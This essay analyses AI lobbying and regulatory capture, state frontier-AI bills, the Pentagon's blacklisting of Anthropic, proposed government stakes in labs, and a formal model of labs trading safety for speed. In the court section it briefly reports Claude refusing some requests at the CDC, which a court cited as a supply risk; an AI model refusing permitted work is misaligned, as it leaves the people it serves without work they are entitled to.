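C is the outcome for the covered group, U is the outcome for the uncovered group, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the rule. The outcome could be the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, the money a new developer raises, or the number of developers that enter. Subtracting the change in the uncovered group removes changes that would have happened without the rule, such as those caused by rising chip prices or an investment boom. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used this method to study the GDPR. They compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States, and found that European technology companies lost investment after the law took effect.

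For frontier AI, a comparison between regions would probably fail, as it did in the app study, because almost every leading American lab is based in California or sells there, and a lab that delays a model because of EU rules may delay it everywhere. Researchers would do better to compare models just above a threshold with models just below it, and check whether release times were already diverging before the rule. They would also have to exclude delays with other causes. In 2026, Anthropic chose to put off training its next model, and a careless researcher would count that delay as an effect of regulation.

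Even then, there are so few labs that one more or one fewer company like xAI would change the result. Researchers would also need case histories of developers that tried to reach the frontier and gave up, including whether they ran out of money, chips or customers before any rule applied to them. A failed start-up has an incentive to blame the government, so documents from before the failure, such as budgets and letters to investors, would be better evidence than interviews afterwards. Legislators could help by requiring covered developers to report their compliance spending and how many days each review takes.

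## What AI companies have lobbied for and what they obtained

It is too early to tell from market data whether AI laws entrench any company. But companies have been asking legislators for changes since at least 2022, and many of those requests are public. Comparing the requests with the texts legislators adopted is a more direct test of both kinds of capture.

### Why dilution may be the bigger danger

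Every company covered by a rule gains when the rule is weakened, but a company gains from a stricter rule only if its rivals suffer more than it does. An industry can therefore usually unite against a rule, but tends to split over one that favours some of its members.

A weak law can also do harm, because legislators can point to it as proof that they have acted, and because a weak federal law can displace stronger state ones. During the 2025 fight over a federal moratorium on state AI laws, an essay in Tech Policy Press argued that weak regulation is as bad as none. It called for bans on the worst abuses, testing before deployment and stronger antitrust enforcement.

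*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, was the first systematic study of the question, and its main results favour the dilution view. Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, mostly American, and excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Besides agenda-setting, advocacy and control of information, interviewees named four other important channels: industry influence over academic research (in ten interviews), the social and intellectual status of AI executives (seven), the media (seven), and donations and gifts (four).

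Only three interviews touched on companies using policy against competitors. One economist said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another expert said companies weren't trying to build such barriers because their products weren't yet profitable. That was a reasonable view in early 2024, but it implies that the motive for entrenchment has grown with the labs' revenue. A former congressional staffer described something close to entrenchment, saying that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that its competitors have to catch up while it spends nothing more.

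These interviews show what informed people believe. The counts are the number of interviews in which a channel came up as important, and they don't measure how often companies use it or whether it works. Wei showed the interviewees a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, which probably made them more likely to name those on the list. Excluding company staff avoided self-serving answers, but it also left out the people who know what the companies asked for. Most interviewees didn't think industry had already captured American AI policy.

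Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety research can become a way to weaken regulation. The legal scholar Tim Wu distinguishes technology that helps a company avoid an existing law from political action, such as lobbying, that changes the law. Yew and Judge say technology can also change the law, because a lab that designs its own safety tests looks like the technical authority and can then offer voluntary commitments in place of a statute. In 2023, for example, OpenAI suggested that the American government concentrate on developing "nascent" methods of evaluation. A year later, Anthropic said the "nascency" of those methods was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early.

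Yew and Judge don't claim that safety techniques are ineffective. They interpret company statements using Wu's framework, which can show that an argument is convenient for a company but not that it persuaded a legislator. The argument may also have been correct, since evaluation methods were immature in 2024. One test of a company's sincerity is whether it drops the argument as the methods improve. Anthropic dropped it in June 2026, when it asked for mandatory testing.

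### Attempts to measure influence

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news reports for signs of capture. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, bribery, sponsoring conferences and exaggerating what AI can do, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The justifications they recorded were mostly arguments against regulation, most commonly that it stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%). This fits dilution, but the list has no separate category for companies seeking stricter rules to hurt rivals, so the totals can't show which kind of capture is more common.

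The results also depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They took 25 from a collection of articles on capture that colleagues had compiled, and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues also count breaches of copyright and privacy law as capture, a broader definition than Carpenter and Moss's. The researchers acknowledge that their results can't show any effect on regulation. The study is most useful as a catalogue of capture mechanisms.

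*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower idea called information capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical material that outsiders can't match. American agencies generally have to invite public comments before they make a rule. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

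Businesses cited sources less often than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. Thirty-eight commenters, including civil society groups and universities as well as companies, made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. When businesses cited their own research, however, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

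Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. But a company that can meet officials privately has less need to overwhelm them with public comments, and a lab's unsourced claim about its own model may carry weight because no outsider can check it. The study doesn't measure whether the comments changed any rule. It cites earlier work by Alexander Love, who analyzed 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. If companies are capturing AI policy, most of the evidence is probably outside the public comments.

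### Company positions, 2022 to 2025

| Proposal | For | Against, or seeking lighter terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models, 2022–2024 | European Digital SME Alliance | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Aleph Alpha | Adopted in two tiers |
| American licensing agency, 2023 | OpenAI | IBM, which preferred rules for particular uses | Congress never created it |
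| California SB 1047, 2024 | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Governor vetoed it |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft; Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed; xAI signed the safety chapter only | Meta refused to sign | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act |
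| California SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, Meta, technology trade associations | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic, for the version the governor signed | Leading the Future, a political committee | Signed after amendments |

Altman's 2023 request for licences comes closest to what the entrenchment argument predicts, because a licence determines who may compete. But within days OpenAI said that licences and audits shouldn't apply to companies or open-source projects below a significant capability threshold. That would have spared most start-ups, though not a challenger close to the frontier. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. If OpenAI had wanted licences mainly to keep competitors out, it would have had more reason to want them in 2025, after DeepSeek had nearly caught up. But Washington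 had also turned against regulation by then, so Altman may only have been adapting to his audience.

OpenAI sought lighter regulation in Europe before it called for licensing in Washington. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had sent EU officials a paper in 2022 arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Earlier drafts of the AI Act had suggested that general-purpose systems could count as inherently high-risk. The version the European Parliament approved in 2023 instead gave the makers of such models a shorter list of duties. This is a fairly clear case of a company seeking a weaker rule and legislators moving in that direction, though Google and Microsoft wanted the same thing and nobody can isolate OpenAI's influence.

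Later that year France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties with codes of conduct. Their position suited two European challengers, Aleph Alpha and Mistral, the latter advised by France's former digital minister. The final Act kept binding duties but exempted open-weight models from some of them, unless they fell in the stricter tier, which almost no model had reached. An interviewee in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* described industry attempts to widen the open-source exemption and raise the compute threshold as ways to weaken the Act.

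This lobbying helped companies behind the frontier more than it helped OpenAI, so it weakened the Act without entrenching the leader. But it didn't help every small company. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, wanted the Act to impose duties on model makers because its members build products on other companies' models. If the maker doesn't have to test and document a model, the small firm that uses it may have to.

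The EU's code of practice, which explains how model makers can comply with the Act, got weaker over successive drafts. Birhane and colleagues say the drafters weakened it at every stage until the protections for human rights became optional. As a result, every signatory has less work to do, but the large developers with models in the stricter tier gain most.

Looser rules can also favour incumbents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package to simplify EU digital laws, which would make it easier to use sensitive personal data to train AI. An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press argues that small companies would struggle to document the "appropriate" safeguards the proposal requires, while dominant companies could process sensitive data at scale. This is plausible because interpreting a vague rule costs money, and large companies already have lawyers to do it.

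### California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill only with changes. It wanted legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to prevent the state from penalising a company before its model had caused harm. In August the legislature dropped the agency, limited the penalties the state could impose before harm occurred, and removed perjury charges for false statements to the state. It also exempted developers who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

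The change on adapted models helped small developers and users of open-weight models. The other changes mainly helped large developers, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, publicly credited Anthropic with some of the amendments, which is unusually good evidence of influence. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, this counts as capture only if the amendments also made the bill worse for the public. People who wanted the state to act before a disaster think they did, while Anthropic argued that the original version would have written immature tests into law.

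OpenAI opposed even the amended bill, saying Congress should handle the matter. Governor Newsom vetoed it partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and left out smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. The threshold that addressed the complaint about entrenchment thus became a reason for the veto. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that large parts of the tech industry fought the bill hard, although it required only basic documentation and review from a few companies.

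Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder from the start and focused on transparency. It still called for independent audits from 2030. Shortly before the final vote, the legislature removed the audits, which helped large developers, and added the $500 million revenue threshold, which helped small ones. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. OpenAI asked California to accept a federal testing agreement or the EU's code of practice as sufficient, which would have helped companies that had already signed one. The final law lets a federal rule substitute for the state's only for incident reports, and only if the state approves that rule.

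Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated substantial amendments to New York's RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, replaced a test based on training costs with one based on revenue, and brought most of the text into line with California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and gained a new oversight office.

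The lower fines in New York's law helped only companies large enough to be covered by it, while the new revenue threshold exempted some smaller developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result but still called for a federal law. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53. It probably supported New York's similar text three months later in large part because SB 53 was already in force, so complying with both would take little extra work.

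In both states, the amendments generally weakened the duties of large companies and exempted more small ones. This is close to what Peltzman's model predicts, a bargain in which each organised group gets something. A lab trying to entrench itself against smaller competitors would instead want stricter duties and fewer exemptions.

### Overriding state laws, and the bills of 2026

The moratorium on state AI laws would have blocked far more than frontier rules. State laws on how people use AI often apply to small companies, so a start-up selling hiring software could have benefited as much as Google. The frontier laws of California and New York exempt small developers, so overriding them helps only the large ones. In December 2025, after the Senate had rejected the moratorium, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Only Congress or the courts can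 override a state statute, so the order is not the ban on state regulation that Birhane and colleagues describe.

WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB 3444, which would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for catastrophic harm if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed the bill. The shield would have been worth most to companies with large assets to lose and the most capable models, and it is hard to see as anything but dilution. It would also have given OpenAI roughly what Sacks says the labs want, which is protection from lawsuits in return for paperwork. The Illinois legislature later passed SB 315, which requires outside audits.

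Bullock criticises Anthropic for backing the industry's October draft of a federal bill, which would help large companies more than Anthropic's own June requests would. Anthropic may have accepted the draft as the best bill that could pass a Republican Congress. Stronger bills have a better chance in the new Congress, so Anthropic's position on them will test that explanation.

One change in the FRONTIER Act fits the entrenchment argument. Between the June draft and the July bill, the sponsors extended the heavier duties to well-funded challengers with few customers. The change also makes sense for safety, but evidence that a leading lab asked for it would strengthen the entrenchment argument, which has so far lacked evidence of this kind.

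### Who is spending what

Companies have to report their federal lobbying expenses every quarter. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, a record for each company, according to Quartz (2026), citing CNBC. Their combined total was 23% higher than in the previous quarter. Anthropic's spending has grown especially fast. It spent $210,000 in 2023 (Washington Examiner, *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*), and it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Axios lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the main subjects of Anthropic's lobbying.

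OpenAI and Anthropic now spend about as much on lobbying as some much older companies. Nvidia reported $1.25 million for the same quarter and Oracle $2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The largest technology companies still spend much more. Meta was again the biggest spender among them in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists that quarter, including 174 for Alphabet and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

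These totals don't show how much a company spent on frontier rules, because they also cover other issues, such as privacy and child safety for Meta and chip exports for Nvidia. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) counted AI work alone and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for it in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders. Companies list subjects and bill numbers in their filings but don't have to say which side they took.

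Election spending is larger and its purpose is clearer. The best-funded committee is Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch in August 2025 to oppose strict AI rules, especially at state level. It said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million by the end of that year. It named Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, so the donation doesn't prove that OpenAI shares the committee's position, though it is hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier calls for licensing.

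Birhane and colleagues also name Mark Zuckerberg as a founder of Leading the Future, but Meta set up separate committees. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had committed $65 million to these committees, mainly for state elections. That month, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Most of the early money supported lighter rules. At their rate in the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would spend less than $13 million a year on lobbying, about a tenth of what Leading the Future had raised by the end of 2025. Meta and the investors who fund Leading the Future stand to gain from weak regulation, just as Anthropic may gain from strict regulation. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in AI start-ups, and Meta has released open-weight models that strict rules could have kept off the market. Accusing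 Anthropic of regulatory capture also helps them argue for lighter rules, whether or not the accusation is true.

### What a company's support for a rule proves

A lab may support a rule because it believes in it, wants a reputation for care, prefers one national standard to fifty state laws, or expects the rule to hurt its rivals. Some interviewees in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* accepted companies' stated concern for public safety as sincere. Others thought that a large company might back a rule to embarrass a competitor, or that people with more selfish aims could co-opt a sincere position.

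Bayes' rule shows how much a given position should change an observer's mind. Let A stand for a lab that seeks advantage, C for one acting on conviction and S for the position it takes. Then

odds of A against C after seeing S = odds before × P(S | A) / P(S | C)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab seeking advantage would back a frontier bill 60% of the time, and a lab convinced that regulation is needed would back it 90% of the time. A lab's support for the bill then lowers the odds that it is seeking advantage by only a third. Suppose also that a lab seeking advantage might ask lawmakers to exempt the competitors just behind it 10% of the time, and a convinced lab 50% of the time. That request alone would lower the odds by four-fifths. A request about a particular clause can therefore be stronger evidence of a lab's motives than an endorsement of the bill.

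Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium suggests that a single national standard is not its main goal. Its endorsement of SB 53, which includes a revenue exemption, is weaker evidence that it isn't trying to entrench its position. Its requests on SB 1047 show that it will also lobby to weaken a law that would bind it. Its support for export controls is harder to interpret, because the controls would slow Chinese developers whose cheap open-weight models compete with Anthropic's, but Anthropic has also long described those developers as a security risk.

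OpenAI's record fits a preference for uniform and fairly light rules. Offering the company a federal law that is uniform but strict would help show which of the two it cares about. Senator Cantwell wants independent audits before release, and OpenAI should be able to accept them in exchange for overriding state laws if its main objection is to the patchwork those laws create. If it opposes such a bill, it was probably objecting to regulation itself.

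If a company's motive is reputation, its public statements should differ from what it tells legislators. Public-records requests have uncovered some private submissions, including OpenAI's European paper, and legislatures could publish every proposed amendment with the name of the company that sent it. The best evidence that a company was seeking an advantage would be its estimates of what a clause would cost it and its rivals. Companies rarely release such estimates, but the plaintiffs in the September antitrust case may obtain some if the court lets the case go ahead.

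A company's support for a regulation is more credible when the regulation would hurt its own business. Musk supported SB 1047 although it would have covered his company xAI. This is some evidence that he was sincere, but xAI was behind OpenAI at the time and could have gained if the law slowed OpenAI down. Support would be stronger evidence if a lab kept asking for the same rule after its competitive position changed. Anthropic asked for strict testing while it was one of the leaders, so whether it still supports the same tests will be more informative if it falls behind and they start to delay its attempt to catch up.

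## How a government can control a lab, and the case for doing so

A government can put pressure on a lab without passing a new law. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its model Claude. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, officials blacklisted the company.

Blacklisting is one of several ways to control a lab. The table puts them roughly in order of how much they let officials decide.

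| Form of control | What officials can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive shares | Nothing directly, though the public gains if the company does | Intel, 2025 |
| Purchasing power | The terms on which the state will buy | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause |
| Security designation | Whether government contractors may use the lab's products | Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Release approval | Whether and when a finished model reaches customers | The clearance regime the White House considered in May 2026 |
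| Golden share | Whether certain named company decisions go ahead | U.S. Steel, 2025 |
| Compelled production | Whom the lab must supply, and perhaps on what terms | The threat to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act |
| State-run project | What to train, who works on it and who may use it | The Manhattan Project |

An official who can refuse to approve a release can tell a lab which changes would earn approval, despite having no power to order the lab to build anything. Those changes might have nothing to do with safety. Amodei's June proposal tried to prevent this by limiting the government's power to four named risks.

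In a state-run project, officials make all the important choices, even if private companies do much of the work, as DuPont did for the Manhattan Project. The president can't simply take over a lab. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, as Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping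 a use.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so other labs faced the same demand.

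Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had no general objection to military work, and *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) points out that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. The German broadcaster DW quoted him calling the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security.

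On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

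A blacklist gives officials much more power over a lab than a purchase does, because it can threaten far more revenue. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told the court that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mostly because other customers would leave.

The designation rested on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system. A federal judge in California suspended the designation under that statute in March. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under that act, refused in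 April to suspend the designation under it while the court considered the case.

The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Nothing in section 3252 allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the public announcement. The department had earlier given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and officials kept discussing its new Mythos model with the company after the designation. Lin noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

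On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority decided that the 2018 act requires only a reasonable judgement that a product is risky, even if its maker means no harm. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal of some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and on Anthropic's alleged objection to a military operation. Lin had given both little weight. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the act required malicious intent.

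Both courts can be right about the statutes, which are worded differently, but their conclusions on free speech are hard to reconcile. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Until Anthropic wins, contractors that use its models in federal work risk breaching their contracts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

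Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he thinks a supplier the military depends on can't keep control over lawful uses of its product. The concern is reasonable. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to the limits, and a commander wouldn't want to have to do that during an operation.

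That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes uniforms for the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials add that no lab can promise to keep its safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. Labs that were never part of the dispute also face this pressure, since they now know that a refusal may lead to a designation.

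The government never carried out its other threat, to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, so no court has ruled on it. The Act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first. Its regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't sell the item. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were regular terms, and that a Claude retrained to refuse less would be a new product. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract. The government's argument looks stronger for the model the Pentagon already had, and Anthropic's looks stronger for any order to train a new one.

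### Income, votes and vetoes

The Trump administration has also been buying into companies. A share can give its owner income, votes or a veto, and three deals from 2025 show how a government can acquire one of these without the others.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of Intel, the chip maker, which made it the largest shareholder. Most of the money was grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it shares in any gains but has very little say in how the company is run. It can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip-making business, which discourages Intel from doing so.

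A government can put political pressure on a company even if it has no shareholder votes. Two weeks before the deal, when the government owned no shares in Intel, Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan went to the White House, kept his job and agreed to the sale.

The Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. In return, the Pentagon received preferred stock that it can convert into common stock and a ten-year warrant to buy more. Straight Arrow News puts its effective stake at 15%. Common stock normally carries votes, and the largest shareholder can influence who sits on the board, though 15% isn't enough to decide anything alone. The Pentagon has more power over MP as a customer than as a shareholder. It guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years and promised that there would be buyers for all the magnets from a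 planned factory.

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the president received a golden share, a holding that gives a government a veto over named company decisions, whatever its economic size. The share provides the government no income. U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to close certain plants or to move production abroad or its headquarters out of Pittsburgh. That September, the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned the company that Trump would use the golden share.

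A golden share in a frontier lab could let the government veto the publication of model weights, the sale of the company to foreigners, the location of its data centres or changes to the uses that the lab forbids. The government couldn't use a veto to make a lab train a new model, but a veto over withdrawing a product is close to an order to keep supplying it. With such a veto, the Pentagon could have kept Claude under its existing terms, though it would still have needed Anthropic's consent to change them.

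### The ownership proposals of 2026

OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper that would invest in frontier labs and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households. In early June, Senator Sanders proposed that the government take half of the big AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Trump confirmed on 5 June that his administration was also considering taking stakes. Trump said the public could become "a partner with the companies", and that he and Sanders weren't that far apart on the economics.

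By July OpenAI was discussing giving the US government 5% of its shares, worth nearly $43 billion at its valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted Google, Meta, Anthropic and the other American developers to put the same proportion into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026) notes that OpenAI's idea did not include the board positions that Sanders wants. Amodei has proposed taxing AI companies to pay for a basic income, which would raise money without giving the state any shares.

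Sanders's bill would give a $7 trillion public fund 50% of the labs' voting shares. With half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority, and could pass one with the support of a single other shareholder. The government would decide what the labs do, whereas under OpenAI's plan it would mainly be an investor that gains if the shares rise.

None of this has happened. In July the talks with OpenAI were still conceptual, no other lab had said whether it would contribute, and a fund would probably need an act of Congress. Sanders's bill hadn't had a committee hearing, and it will lapse in January. The administration can sometimes get shares in companies without new legislation by making them a condition of grants. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine companies $2 billion for quantum computing in return for equity. But the leading labs raise their money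 from private investors, so officials would need something else to offer them, such as contracts or permits.

### The case for control

The most basic argument for control is democratic. The executives of a few companies decide what the most capable models will refuse to do, who gets them first and how much risk is acceptable. If AI becomes as powerful as those executives predict, people would normally expect a government to make these decisions. Voters cannot remove Altman or Amodei the way they can remove a president.

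The Pentagon dispute complicates this argument, because a cabinet secretary made the decisions and a judge found that he had punished a critic. Presidential control isn't the same as control by voters. Congress could set limits on military AI by statute, after a public debate, and apply them to every supplier. That would be more democratic than letting either Hegseth or Amodei decide, and it wouldn't require the government to own or run a lab.

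Supporters also argue that the public should share the gains. If AI replaces workers, income will move from wages, which governments tax heavily, to the owners of companies. A tax on profits raises little from firms that lose money for years until they turn a profit, but a government that owns shares in them gains as soon as their value rises. Lutnick made a related argument about Intel, saying that taxpayers who fund a company should own part of it.

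The gains from a 5% stake would be small, though. If a fund held OpenAI's $43 billion and paid out 5% of its value annually, each of America's roughly 130 million households would get about $16 a year. A fund that held $7 trillion could pay each household about $2,700. So the argument from shared gains supports a large stake or a large tax much better than it supports OpenAI's offer.

Security is a stronger reason for involving the government. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the results of billions of dollars of work, and a foreign intelligence service has far more resources than an ordinary criminal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, concluded that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to withstand the most capable states. But the agencies can help without taking control, and the government has also failed to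 protect its own data. Hackers stole the records of about 21.5 million people from the federal personnel office in a breach that became public in 2015, and a group called the Shadow Brokers later published hacking tools from the National Security Agency.

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an influential supporter of government control, combined most of these arguments. He wrote that no start-up could keep superintelligence safe from Chinese spies, and that it belonged under a military-style chain of command rather than a company board. He also argued that a secure lead over China would let the United States slow down when the dangers were greatest. He predicted some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028, possibly with the labs as contractors, as Lockheed Martin is for the Pentagon. At the end of 2026 the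 labs were still private and competing with each other.

### Why more racers can mean less caution

Aschenbrenner's last point has a formal counterpart in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

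A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows any capabilities, including its own. With n teams, each one chooses

s = μ / (n × e)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams would both choose complete safety. Five teams would choose s = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. This happens because a team's caution only matters if it wins, and winning is less likely in a bigger field. Cutting a corner improves its chances by just as much as before.

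If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is the capability gap between the top two teams. At any higher level, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. More teams usually means a smaller gap. Merging the leading labs into one project would reduce the number of teams and probably widen the gap, so the model supports a merger, other things being equal.

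A merger can also change the enmity between teams, e. Six labs with an enmity of 0.3 would take the same risk as two national projects with an enmity of 0.9, because n × e is 1.8 in both cases. If nationalising AI made China and the United States much more hostile to each other, it could cancel the benefit of having fewer teams. A project with no domestic competitor would also bring other dangers.

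Even within the model, more teams don't always mean more risk. If differences in skill are large enough, or enmity is low enough, every team chooses complete safety. An extra team can also reduce risk when each team knows only its own capability. Each team then chooses a safety level of s = c / (1 + e(n − 1)), where c is its capability, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. Adding a third team makes the other two less careful, but it also raises the winner's expected capability, which lets the winner choose more safety. The second effect is larger when enmity is below one-seventh, provided no team was already completely safe.

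Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information about labs' capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. A lab that knows its rival is just behind has a reason to hurry. This is a problem for capability oversight, because labs can learn from published test results how close their competitors are.

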